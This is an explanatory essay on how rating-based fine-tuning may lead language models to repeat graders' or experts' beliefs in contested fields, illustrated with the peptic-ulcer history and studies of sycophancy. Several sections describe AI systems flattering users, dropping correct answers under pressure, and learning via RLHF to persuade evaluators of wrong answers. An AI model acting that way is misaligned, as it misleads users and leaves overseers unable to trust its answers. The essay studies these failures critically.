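# Preference fine-tuning and what graders already believe in contested fields

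## How models are trained on ratings, and where ratings cannot be checked

A large language model is a program that produces text. Developers first train it to imitate a huge amount of existing writing, a stage called pretraining. In post-training, which is everything after that, they adjust it until it answers questions usefully. Much of post-training relies on ratings. People or other models compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Raters can usually tell a clear summary from a muddled one, but on a question nobody has settled, they may have little to go on beyond their existing beliefs. The finished model may then give the raters' belief where it would earlier have given a mixture of views. Whether that happens depends on how each stage of training works.

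### The stages of training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. It receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that actually came next would have been more probable. Repeating this over trillions of words produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage plausibly. The procedure optimizes for accurate prediction, whether or not the text is true. Where documents disagree, the best prediction spreads probability over the rival claims, in proportions that depend on the context. A base model may complete a sentence from a textbook with one claim and a sentence from a dissenter's letter with another. Calling a base model undecided means only that its answers vary in this way, not that it has weighed any evidence.

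Models are usually pretrained and then trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) bases its account of AI risk on this recipe. In practice, developers add a shorter step before RLHF, called supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect example answers that people write or select and train the model to predict them word by word. The model learns the form of a helpful reply from these examples, and it can learn content too. If every example on a disputed question takes the same side, the model moves to that side before anyone has compared two answers.

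In the next stage, preference fine-tuning, developers have the model write two or more answers to the same question. A grader, who may be a person or another language model, picks the better one under written guidelines that typically ask for helpful and accurate replies. Thousands of these choices make up the training data, which records the winning answer but seldom the reason it won. A grader may have preferred an answer for its clarity, for its evidence, or because it agreed with what the grader believed, and the choice is usually recorded the same way in each case.

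Graders cannot read every answer that a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to score answers in their place. The reward model is usually a language model modified to output a single number. For each pair of answers that graders compared, training raises the score of the preferred answer and lowers the score of the other. The reward model then scores new answers using whatever patterns predict the graders' choices, including patterns that are not in the guidelines.

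In reinforcement learning, the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Without a constraint, this can produce strange text that happens to score well, so developers add a penalty for straying from the model they started with. The balance between reward and penalty sets the optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training pushes the model towards high reward and away from its starting point. The weaker the penalty, the more a small but consistent difference in score changes the answers.

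Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the same comparisons without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each winning answer relative to the losing one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. The model still picks up the graders' leanings from these comparisons.

Human ratings are slow and expensive, and developers now get many comparisons from AI graders. An AI grader is a language model that reads a question and some candidate answers, often with written principles or a marking scheme, and chooses between the answers or scores each one. Its own leanings come from its pretraining text and from the graders used in its post-training. Replacing people with models therefore changes whose beliefs might influence the ratings, but doesn't rule out such influence.

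### Rewards that a program can check

Some rewards need no grader's opinion. If the task is to write a function that sorts a list, a program can run the function on test cases and reward the model when the output is right. If the task is to prove a theorem in a formal language, a proof checker can verify every step, and it will accept a valid proof even if a mathematician is sure the theorem is false. Tests may miss cases, and a model may find an unintended way to pass, but these flaws do not depend on anyone's opinions about the subject.

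Most questions about medicine, economics or history have no such checker, so the reward depends on judgement. That judgement may still be well founded. A physician grading an answer about the dose of a common drug can look the dose up, but for the cause of a poorly understood disease, the only reference is a literature that may itself be wrong. Automated marking does not help in that case, because a program that compares replies with a stored answer key is still applying somebody's earlier judgement, however consistently it does so.

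A contested field is one in which competent people disagree, or agree on a false view, because the decisive tests are missing, slow or disputed. While experts share a false view (a consensus error), their field looks much like one that has found the answer, and graders in it will not feel that they are guessing. The clearest examples therefore come from the past, where later evidence has settled the question.

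### Acid, stress and a bacterium

Peptic ulcers are sores in the lining of the stomach or of the duodenum, the first part of the intestine. In the mid-1980s most physicians blamed them on acid and stress, while two Australians, the pathologist Robin Warren and the young physician Barry Marshall, blamed a bacterium. The evidence that most physicians held this view comes from later accounts, not a survey from the time, but those accounts agree that the bacterial view was a minority one. According to the Nobel Assembly's *Press release* (2005) on Warren and Marshall's prize, physicians in 1982 considered stress and lifestyle the major causes. *Helicobacter pylori the Latent Human Pathogen or an Ancestral Commensal Organism* emphasizes acid instead, citing the maxim "no acid-no ulcer". The gastroenterologist Walter Peterson, whom Good Morning America counted among the "skeptical majority", remembered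 that Marshall called him and his colleagues the "Acid Mafia".

In *Ulcers and Bacteria I*, Thagard (1997) reconstructed how the minority view arose. In 1979 Warren noticed spiral bacteria in a biopsy from an inflamed stomach. Physicians generally believed the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive there for long. Other researchers had seen such organisms before but attached no medical importance to them. Marshall joined Warren in 1981. About thirty attempts to grow the bacterium failed, in part because the laboratory threw its plates away after two days. In April 1982 a culture stayed in the incubator for five days over the Easter weekend, and colonies appeared. By October Marshall had results from a study of 100 patients. Only those with gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, carried the bacterium, and all 13 with a duodenal ulcer had it.

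Many gastroenterologists found the idea preposterous. In January 1983 Marshall submitted a report to the Australian Gastroenterology Society's meeting, which accepted 59 of 67 submissions and rejected his. It looks as if the judges marked it down because they did not believe it, though the rejection alone does not show their motive. The Lancet published the full study in 1984. In mid-1984, according to the Lasker Foundation, Marshall tested his hypothesis on himself by swallowing a culture of the bacterium in beef broth.

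The doubters had reasonable objections. A correlation in 100 patients does not show which condition came first. The Nobel Assembly estimates that the bacterium, now named *Helicobacter pylori*, lives in about half of all people, and that only 10 to 15 per cent of those infected ever develop an ulcer. Swallowing it had shown that it could inflame a stomach, but not that it could cause an ulcer. Drugs that reduced acid did heal ulcers, though the ulcers often came back. The most persuasive evidence eventually came from killing the bacterium and waiting to see whether the ulcer returned. In February 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) called the drop in recurrence the strongest evidence for the bacterium's role. Its statement, *Helicobacter Pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease* (1994), recommended antimicrobial drugs for every infected ulcer patient, yet the panel judged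 a causal link to ulcers "more difficult to establish" than the link to gastritis. By 2005 the Nobel Assembly attributed more than 90 per cent of duodenal ulcers and up to 80 per cent of gastric ulcers to the infection.

Suppose a company had built a language model in 1985, pretrained it on the medical writing of the day and hired gastroenterologists to rate its answers. The pretraining text on ulcers would have been overwhelmingly about acid, with only the Lancet study and a few older reports of stomach bacteria as exceptions. Asked what causes ulcers, the base model would usually have named acid and stress, and occasionally infection. A gastroenterologist compares two of its answers. One explains how the stomach secretes acid and recommends cimetidine, a drug that blocks the secretion. The other says the same but adds that recent work in Perth points to a bacterium, so antibiotics may be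 worth a trial. The gastroenterologist can confirm that cimetidine works as described and that the Perth study exists, but cannot confirm which account of the cause is true. If raters mark the second answer down as a fringe view somewhat more often than they mark it up, the comparisons will favor the acid account for reasons unrelated to how well either answer reports the evidence.

The best answer in 1985 was close to the second one, with acid as the established view and infection as a serious but untested rival, rather than a confident "bacteria". The example also makes dissent look more reliable than it is, because physicians now know that this dissenting view was right. Most fringe theories of disease fail, so a rater who marks them down will usually improve the model. Marking them down does harm in the minority of cases where the fringe view is true, and the rater cannot identify those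 cases at the time.

### Two warnings about fallible raters

The worry that training on approval might teach a model to seek approval at the expense of truth predates the chatbots that made such training famous. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, an essay for Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, Cotra (2021) compared the developers of a powerful model to an eight-year-old who inherits a company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can judge applicants only by how they behave in tests that a child can devise. Some applicants want to serve the child's real interests, some want to make the child happy in the short term, and some have plans of their own, but all may pass. Cotra called the approval-seeking kind of model a Sycophant and argued that it is dangerous because human evaluators are fallible and will sometimes approve of bad behaviour that looks good.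 For example, a financial adviser model could earn high approval by putting customers into Ponzi schemes.

A Ponzi scheme eventually collapses, and its customers find out. In a contested field, raters may be sincerely wrong for a decade with no collapse to learn from, so the ulcer case is worse than her Ponzi example in one respect. It is milder in another, because a model could simply become more likely to repeat what its raters think, without any scheming or deceit.

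Another example in the essay explains why training might favour the wrong lesson. A neural network shown many red objects of one shape, all with the same made-up name, will probably learn that the name means "red", although the name could equally refer to the shape. Training can stop at the first rule that fits the examples. "Say what is true" and "say what the grader believes" likewise fit the same ratings wherever the grader is right. Where the grader is wrong and rates accordingly, the ratings fit only the rule about belief. Cotra also reported the optimists' reply that a model rewarded for honest answers where people can check them may well answer honestly where people are confused or mistaken, because plain honesty is the simpler rule to learn. Her own view leaned towards the pessimists, though she called it "fairly unstable". She offered an analogy and described open disagreements,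 but gave no measurements.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the point about raters more sharply in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect catastrophe from advanced AI, published on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website. Human raters, he wrote, make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". Random errors, such as ticking the wrong box by accident, tend to cancel when a reward model is trained on enough comparisons. More ratings do not remove errors that all lean the same way; they only teach the reward model to predict those errors better. Asking five gastroenterologists in 1985 instead of one would have removed slips of attention but not the shared belief that acid caused ulcers.

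Yudkowsky gave no experiment for this, and he drew from it a far larger conclusion, that a system which perfectly maximised its raters' rewards would kill them. The narrower claim about systematic error does not depend on the larger one. Pretraining corrects a language model through text, which weakens another argument on his list that might otherwise ease the worry about ulcers. He argued that when a system holds a wrong belief about the world, "reality hits back", meaning that its predictions fail and training corrects it, whereas its goals receive no such correction. But pretraining in 1985 would have penalised a model for failing to predict what physicians wrote, and they mostly blamed acid for ulcers. Training could have corrected that belief only after somebody had run the trials and published them.

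### The argument in five premises

Neither Cotra nor Yudkowsky was writing about contested science. Extending their point to it takes five premises.

1. *The base model is undecided.* Before post-training, its answers to a contested question vary, and views other than the majority's have a real share of the probability.
2. *Graders favour what they believe.* When they cannot check two answers of similar quality, they choose the one that agrees with them more often than chance would produce.
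3. *The reward model learns this.* It gives higher scores to answers that match the graders' beliefs, including answers to questions that the graders never saw. Under DPO the language model absorbs the same pattern directly.
4. *Optimisation magnifies it.* A slight advantage in score, applied throughout training, grows into an answer that the model gives nearly every time.
5. *Nothing later corrects it.* Further training, new evidence in a user's question and fresher pretraining text all fail to move the model back when the evidence changes.

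Any of these could fail while the others held. If the base model of 1985 had already named acid in 99 answers out of 100, the ratings would have changed little, and the error would have come from the pretraining text. If gastroenterologists had rewarded answers that admitted uncertainty, the same training would have made the model more candid. A successor model, pretrained on the trials of the following decade, might have dropped the acid theory about as fast as physicians did, or faster.

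If all five hold, preference fine-tuning trains a model to give the majority opinion in a contested field, as its graders hold it, with near certainty. If that opinion is wrong, the model now consistently repeats a mistake on which the base model's answers were still divided.

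## Agreeing with the user, with the grader and with the field

In 1985 a patient, a hired rater and a gastroenterology textbook could each have named a different cause for the same ulcer, so a language model that learned to agree with one would have contradicted the other two. Most research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree too readily, concerns agreement with the user. The argument about contested fields mainly concerns agreement with graders and with the experts whose opinions they may have absorbed.

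### Three beliefs that an answer can match

An answer shows user agreement if it matches the belief the user has shown, grader agreement if it matches what the grader believed before reading any reply, and consensus agreement if it matches the majority view of the field's experts. An answer can be true or false whichever of these beliefs it matches, if any.

A single answer that matches someone's belief does not show why the model gave it. To test whether a model tends to agree with users, graders or the field, a researcher has to change the belief and see whether the answers change with it. This is easy for users, because the researcher can keep the question fixed and change only the opinion the user states. For graders, the researcher would have to train two copies of one model on the same questions, with ratings from graders who hold opposite beliefs, and compare the results. Researchers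 can't reverse an expert majority, but they could compare models pretrained on text from before and after most experts in a field changed their minds.

The three beliefs also reach the model by different routes. The user's belief is in the prompt, so the model can learn to follow whatever opinion appears there, and can switch sides from one conversation to the next. A hired grader's belief is usually not in the prompt, so the model can learn it only as a fixed lean towards certain answers, whoever is asking. The majority view is already in the pretraining text, and graders who learned it in medical school or looked it up may pass it on again.

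Grader agreement also differs from persuading the grader. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), models trained on imperfect human approval learned to persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong. When the experimenters rewarded correctness instead, correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators in that experiment could form new false beliefs, whereas grader agreement requires only beliefs the grader already had.

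In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalised grader agreement by defining an evaluation simulator, a system that answers with the evaluator's best guess rather than its own. In their setting, the truth may be hidden from the evaluator, who can then reward only the answer that seems most probable. They call a system "robustly capable" if it would earn the best possible reward under any change of circumstances. They proved that every such system is an evaluation simulator if the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the mistakes follow a pattern that a system can learn. No real model is robustly capable, so the theorem shows that the reward favours copying raters' errors, not that a particular chatbot will copy them.

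A second theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some on other questions. Training may then produce either an honest system or a simulator, because both earn full reward on every training question. The proof assumes the training method does not favor either one. The optimists Cotra reported would reject this assumption because they expect honesty to be the simpler rule to learn. The theorem therefore does not settle their dispute with the pessimists.

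### Three versions of the ulcer case

The table below lists the answer that each tendency would reward, next to the cause that physicians now accept for most ulcers. It gives each party a single view, although many physicians of the time blamed both acid and stress.

| Case | User agreement rewards | Grader agreement rewards | Consensus agreement rewards | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User, grader and field all differ | Bacteria | Stress | Acid | Bacteria |
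| All three believe in acid | Acid | Acid | Acid | Bacteria |
| Grader has no view, user suspects stress | Stress | No particular answer | Acid | Bacteria |

Where all three differ, the user happens to be right, so a model that echoes its users gives the true answer. The same model would tell the next patient, who blames a hard job, that stress is the cause. Its first answer was true but useless as advice, because it only repeated what the patient had said.

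If the user, the grader and the field all believe that acid causes ulcers, comparing the model's answers with their opinions would not reveal the mistake. Only evidence from outside the conversation, such as the later trials of antibiotics, could do that.

A grader with no view might be someone hired to judge writing who has no medical training. This grader may prefer the more confident reply, or defer to the user's stated opinion, which would reward the reply that blames stress. If the guidelines tell the grader to look the matter up, a textbook will give acid as the cause. An ignorant grader's ratings aren't necessarily neutral, because they depend on what the grader relies on instead.

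### An update that pleased its users

Sometimes the users are the graders. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and on 28 April it began a full withdrawal. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI called the update "overly flattering or agreeable" and said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

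The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give to ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI said this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies. It believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

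OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval. Its release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and users' approval is a poor way to detect it because a model can earn approval by agreeing with them.

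OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much that data contributed. Preference tuning may not be the main source of models' agreement with users. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that this agreement was largely in place before preference tuning in three open model families.

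In the GPT-4o episode, the users who gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings had also asked the questions, so an answer that agreed with the user also agreed with the grader. Because users believe different things, the easiest way for a model to earn that reward is to agree with whoever is asking. A panel of gastroenterologists who all blamed acid would instead teach the model to give everyone the same answer. The episode is decent evidence that approval ratings can make a model more agreeable, but weak evidence on whether raters' beliefs about a subject affect its answers. The problem was also unusually easy to notice. OpenAI saw it within two days of full release, whereas few people would have had reason to complain about a model that calmly repeated expert opinion.

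### Sceptical users and established science

Two experiments set the user's opinion against the field's, using instruction-tuned models, which have already been through post-training. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested whether such models back away from established science when a user sounds doubtful. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, all small by current standards. The questions covered climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some asked about an established fact, and others presented a common myth as the user's own opinion, which the model ought to correct. Cheon wrote each question in five wordings and varied the user's attitude from neutral through worried and mildly sceptical to strongly sceptical. With further variations in framing, this produced 135,000 single replies.

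The main measure was the rate of phrases that assert the scientific consensus. On climate, Llama's rate nearly tripled, from 0.066 with a neutral user to 0.185 with a strongly sceptical one. Qwen's rose by 0.054, with a softer tone, and Mistral's by only 0.002. None of the models shifted to presenting the consensus and its rejection as equally credible. A user who only sounded worried produced almost no change, which suggests the models were reacting specifically to doubt.

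Counting phrases is a crude way to measure a position, because a reply to a sceptic may mention scientific agreement more often without being any firmer. Cheon therefore asked an independent judge to compare pairs of Llama's replies, and the judge found the reply to the sceptic more assertive in 63.6 per cent of pairs. That is more than chance would produce, but a much smaller effect than the threefold rise suggests.

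The pattern did not hold everywhere. On vaccines, Llama's rebuttals of myths became slightly weaker when the user was sceptical. Over five turns of mounting scepticism about climate, Llama stated the facts less firmly but corrected myths more firmly. Qwen conceded the most overall, and Mistral began to push back. These longer conversations covered a modest number of questions, so the results are rough. Cheon also trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. They were right every time for Llama and Qwen, but at best 72 per cent of the time for Mistral. Mistral's answers may therefore have stayed steady because its internal activity barely reflected the user's doubt.

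In the single replies on climate, Llama moved away from the user and towards the field. The consensus there rests on strong evidence, so the move did no harm. But a user's doubt alone is no reason to become more certain. If a model had behaved this way about ulcers in 1985, someone who doubted the acid theory would have received a firmer statement of it than someone who asked neutrally. Cheon did not include a field whose consensus later proved false. Cheon also did not test models before post-training, so we cannot use the experiment to trace the behaviour to graders.

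### User pressure against supplied evidence

Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, gave models evidence to weigh against the user's opinion. They used the fourth and fifth US National Climate Assessments, reports required by Congress in which experts rate their confidence in each finding as very high, high, medium or low. The researchers extracted 770 claims and asked 19 open models, with 0.27 billion to 32 billion weights, to choose the right confidence level for each.

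Each claim appeared alone, with a summary of the evidence, with the summary and a list of research gaps, or with all of this and the experts' explanation of their confidence. The user was neutral, asserted a wrong confidence level, questioned the right one, or cited researchers who supported the wrong one. Combining the four levels of context with the four user stances gave 16 conditions. The wrong level was always at the far end of the scale, so a user would call a "high" finding "low". The table shows how often three of the models chose the experts' level, in per cent.

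| Model | Neutral user, claim alone | Cited researchers, claim alone | Cited researchers, with evidence | Cited researchers, with evidence and gaps | Cited researchers, with all passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.9 | 4.3 | 38.1 | 35.8 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.5 | 7.4 | 26.6 | 29.2 | 56.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.8 | 28.3 | 24.0 | 19.4 | 49.6 |

When Mistral and Qwen had only the claim, a vague reference to other researchers cut their scores almost to zero, and adding the evidence restored part of the loss. Llama and Google's Gemma-3-12B did worse as the evidence and the research gaps were added, with Gemma falling from 26.9 to 11.7 per cent. A list of open questions may give a model reasons to side with a user who wants a lower rating. All four models recovered once they had the experts' explanation of their confidence, but that passage usually states the confidence level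 in standard terms, so it more or less contains the answer. Even then, the models were wrong in at least four cases out of ten.

A model that always chose "high" would have scored 53.9 per cent, because 415 of the 770 claims carried that label. None of the three models scored that well when a neutral user gave only the claim. The user's messages also ended by asking the model to "rate it accordingly", so part of the drop may have come from models following that instruction. Koneru and colleagues used fixed templates, single exchanges and claims from one source. Their correct answers were the judgements of the assessment's authors, so the scores measured agreement with the consensus while the user pushed for a different answer.

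Llama-3.1-8B pushed back against sceptics in its single replies on climate in Cheon's experiment, but in the second experiment its score with the claim alone fell from 31.8 to 14.7 per cent when users questioned the correct confidence level. The model had to write prose about whether a finding was true in the first experiment and choose a letter on a confidence scale in the second. A model can apparently hold to the consensus on the first kind of question and give way to the user on the second, so neither result is a general measure of its independence.

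### What a low sycophancy score leaves open

Sycophancy tests usually begin with a cue from the user. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five main ways of measuring sycophancy and no consistent definition. Most of the five give the model a cue, such as a user's biography, the question "Are you sure?" or a misleading word. The definition in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) requires a cue, a reply that moves towards it and a resulting loss of independent judgement. Under this definition, if the user has shown no belief, no answer can count as sycophantic, however closely it follows the grader's belief or the majority's.

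Suppose 100 patients ask a model in 1985 what caused their ulcers. Half suspect bacteria and half suspect stress, but the model tells them all it was acid. It never agrees with a user or changes its answer, so its sycophancy score is zero. Its answer always matches the field's majority view but is wrong for nearly all of the patients. A model that learned to answer "stress" from its graders would be equally consistent and also wrong about nearly all of them.

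Many tests measure only whether a model changes its answer to agree with the user. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) recorded each model's answer without any context and then looked for shifts towards the user's answer, so it did not count errors in the first answer. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) does count wrong answers that differ from the user's, but as a separate "independent error rate". Models can be equally accurate on neutral questions yet differ in how well they resist users. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), four personas of one model scored about equally on neutral exam questions. On other questions, where a user repeatedly defended a wrong answer, the personas' accuracy ranged from 81.9 to 8.7 per cent.

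Tests that do compare the answer with the truth need someone to decide what is true. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) counted agreement with a user's false claim as sycophantic and agreement with a true claim as genuine, and used only questions that the model answered correctly without a cue. That works for arithmetic such as 18 − 12. In 1985, however, an answer key would almost certainly have given acid as the cause of ulcers. A model that agreed with a patient who correctly blamed bacteria would have counted as sycophantic, and one that insisted on acid would have passed.

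The problem gets worse when the user brings evidence. In one of the tests that Yang and colleagues used, a model's first answer is challenged with rebuttals that escalate from simple disagreement to citations, and a change from a correct answer to an incorrect one counts as a failure. If the test had used a 1985 answer key, a model that changed its answer after a user cited the Lancet study would have failed too. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a more careful benchmark that labels each user claim for validity, so that graders can tell warranted agreement from unwarranted. In a contested field, those labels would depend on what the people writing them believed.

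To detect whether a model is agreeing with its graders, a researcher needs questions on which the user has shown no opinion and a record of what the graders believed before they rated anything.

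## Whether human raters reward what they already believe

Decades ago, psychologists ran experiments that bear on the argument's second premise, that graders who cannot check an answer tend to choose the one they already believe. They sorted people by their beliefs and then showed them evidence. The participants were journal reviewers and students, who differ from paid raters in important ways. Studies of paid raters are more relevant, but the best known of them did not include questions about the raters' beliefs.

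### Reviewers who disliked the result

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, tested whether reviewers for scientific journals judge a study by its methods or by its conclusion. He used a dispute among psychologists in the 1970s about the effects of rewards. Critics of behaviourism, the school that explains and changes behaviour through reward, claimed that a child who earns prizes for a task loses interest in it once the prizes stop. Almost all behaviourists denied this.

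He made up a study in which preschool children won toys for solving puzzles, and sent the manuscript to 75 guest reviewers for the Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis, which actively promoted behaviourist methods. Every copy had the same introduction and methods. In one version, the rewarded children stayed interested in the puzzles after the prizes ended. Another version used the same graph but swapped the labels of the rewarded group and a comparison group, so that the prizes seemed to have reduced the children's interest. Some reviewers got no results, and the rest got ambiguous results followed by a discussion that favoured one conclusion or the other. Sixty-seven sent in reviews. The table gives their average scores on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 is the worst rating or a recommendation to reject.

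| Version of the paper | Methods | Recommendation | Reviewers who noticed the error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results that suited behaviourists | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25.0 |
| Results that did not | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71.4 |
| No results | 3.4 | 3.4 | 35.7 |
| Mixed results, favourable discussion | 2.5 | 0.5 | 53.8 |
| Mixed results, unfavourable discussion | 2.7 | 1.4 | 28.6 |

The last column shows how many reviewers pointed out a typing error that Mahoney had overlooked. The error put the number of children at eight, which can't be divided into the groups of three described in the methods section. Of the 12 reviewers who read welcome results, 3 pointed this out, compared with 10 of the 14 who read unwelcome ones. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide just under one time in twenty.

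Reviewers who saw no results noticed the error about as often as those who saw welcome ones. That suggests unwelcome results made reviewers look harder, more than welcome results made them careless. The comparison is imperfect because reviewers with a results section could also see a table listing 12 children, which gave them a second chance to notice the error. The two groups with mixed results don't fit the pattern, since reviewers whose copy argued against behaviourism noticed the error less often. With about a dozen reviewers in each group, some of these differences are probably noise.

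The error was real, which matters for anyone who collects ratings. A rater who dislikes a conclusion may mark the answer down for a genuine fault but miss the same fault in the rival answer. Asking raters to explain their choices would not expose this bias, because every explanation could be true.

Mahoney's reviewers also disagreed with one another far more than they expected. They predicted that their scores for methods would agree at about 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, but the actual figure was 0.03. Agreement on the final recommendation was 0.30. Individual judgements were very noisy, but the averages still leaned towards the result that behaviourists wanted, and collecting more ratings does not remove that kind of error.

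The design's weak point is that Mahoney inferred the reviewers' beliefs from the journal they reviewed for and never asked them directly. He also had no comparison group of behaviourism's critics, who should have shown the opposite preference. Reviewers might also favour clear findings over unclear ones whatever their theory, but this cannot explain the main comparison, because both versions reported a clear difference.

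Later experiments tested whether peer reviewers favour positive results. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a notice from the European Association of Science Editors, summarises a trial in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals read versions of a paper that differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers found more errors in the version with no difference and scored the methods of the positive version higher. According to Discover's *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results*, a more recent field experiment also found a preference for positive results, but not a large one, and earlier studies of similar design had generally found larger effects. These experiments support Mahoney's observation that reviewers read the same methods differently depending on the outcome. They do not show that theoretical belief was the reason,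 since a reviewer with no theory may also find a positive result more interesting than a null one.

### Two camps reading the same studies

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, made a comparison that Mahoney lacked by giving the same two invented studies to 48 undergraduates who either supported or opposed capital punishment. One study seemed to confirm what a student believed and the other seemed to contradict it. According to Macmillan's *Confirmation Bias*, a textbook figure drawn from their data, people were more convinced by the evidence that supported their initial attitude. Because supporters and opponents read the same material, neither the quality of the studies nor the direction of the results can explain the difference.

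Lord and his colleagues also expected that if each side accepts the evidence it likes and picks holes in the rest, showing both sides the same mixed evidence could drive them further apart. Psychologists call this attitude polarisation, and it has held up less well than the finding about judgement.

Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies on two controversial issues and again found substantial bias in how people judged the evidence. They also found polarisation in people's own reports of how their attitudes towards capital punishment had changed, and it was generally stronger among people with extreme attitudes. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Psychological Science) concluded that genuine polarisation is "a real but infrequent outcome" of reading mixed evidence. Some apparent polarisation was people with no strong view adopting a moderate one. In *Testing the Marshall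 Hypothesis and Its Antithesis* (2010), 187 undergraduates read material on only one side of the death penalty debate. Students who had opposed the penalty became less opposed, and its supporters did not change significantly.

Preference ratings can go wrong without polarisation. If a rater finds the agreeable answer more convincing, her choice will push the model toward her opinion even if reading the answers didn't change it. The argument about graders uses the better-supported half of the 1979 finding, that people find evidence more convincing when it agrees with them.

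A rater's scepticism about answers that contradict her beliefs may be reasonable and still make the model more certain than the evidence warrants. Someone who knows a hundred careful studies on one side has good reason to doubt a new study that disagrees, and a doctor who doubts a surprising claim about ulcers is often doing her job. But a base model learned from text that discusses those hundred studies, so its answers already reflect them. If the rater then marks answers down for disagreeing with the same studies, the training counts them twice.

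It is less clear how far these results apply to people who rate chatbots. Lord and his colleagues chose students who already held a position, and Mahoney chose reviewers for a journal with an established position. A crowdworker comparing two paragraphs about stomach acid has probably never taken a position on the subject, and their career does not depend on it. A gastroenterologist hired to rate the same paragraphs is much closer to Mahoney's reviewers. If beliefs do affect ratings, the effect may well be stronger among experts, whom developers hire for the questions that crowdworkers cannot judge.

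### What 15,000 choices rewarded

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024, first released in 2023) is the study that most directly examined paid raters. It tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, all now several generations old. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and gave up correct answers when the user asked whether they were sure. When the user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent. The researchers then looked for the origin of this behaviour in the ratings.

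They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness portion of a dataset that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had published. In each comparison a person had chosen between two replies. GPT-4 then labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more polite, funnier or closer to the user's stated or implied beliefs. A statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the choice:

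P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φᵢ is +1 if reply A has more of feature i, −1 if reply B has more, and 0 if they tie. The weight αᵢ measures how strongly raters rewarded that feature, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the sum into a probability. If two replies tie on everything except one feature with a weight of 0.24, the reply with more of it wins 56 per cent of the time.

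On comparisons held back from the fitting, this simple model predicted the human choice 71.3 per cent of the time. A reward model with 52 billion weights, trained on the same kind of data, was right about 72 per cent of the time, so the 23 labels predicted the choices nearly as well as the larger model did.

No single feature moved the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features, though an authoritative tone outranked it in some versions of the analysis. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. The researchers concluded that the data "somewhat" encourages agreement with the user, which is fair for an effect of this size.

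GPT-4 assigned the truthfulness label, so the label reflected GPT-4's judgment of what was true. On a contested question, raters could therefore appear in the regression to reward truth when they were rewarding a belief they shared with GPT-4.

Sharma and colleagues also optimised answers against the reward model used to train Claude 2, by generating up to 32 replies to a question and keeping the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, the chosen ones repeated users' mistakes less often, but they still agreed with users more than replies chosen by the same reward model after a prompt had told it to value truth. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured increased. Some sycophancy was present before that stage, which suggests that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning also contribute to it.

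### One person asking and choosing

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the dataset, describes crowdworkers holding open-ended conversations with a model, asking for help with any text-based task they liked. At every turn, they saw two replies and picked the more helpful and honest one, mostly deciding for themselves what "helpful" meant. The regression appears to show raters rewarding agreement with somebody else's opinion, but the person who chose each reply had also written the question.

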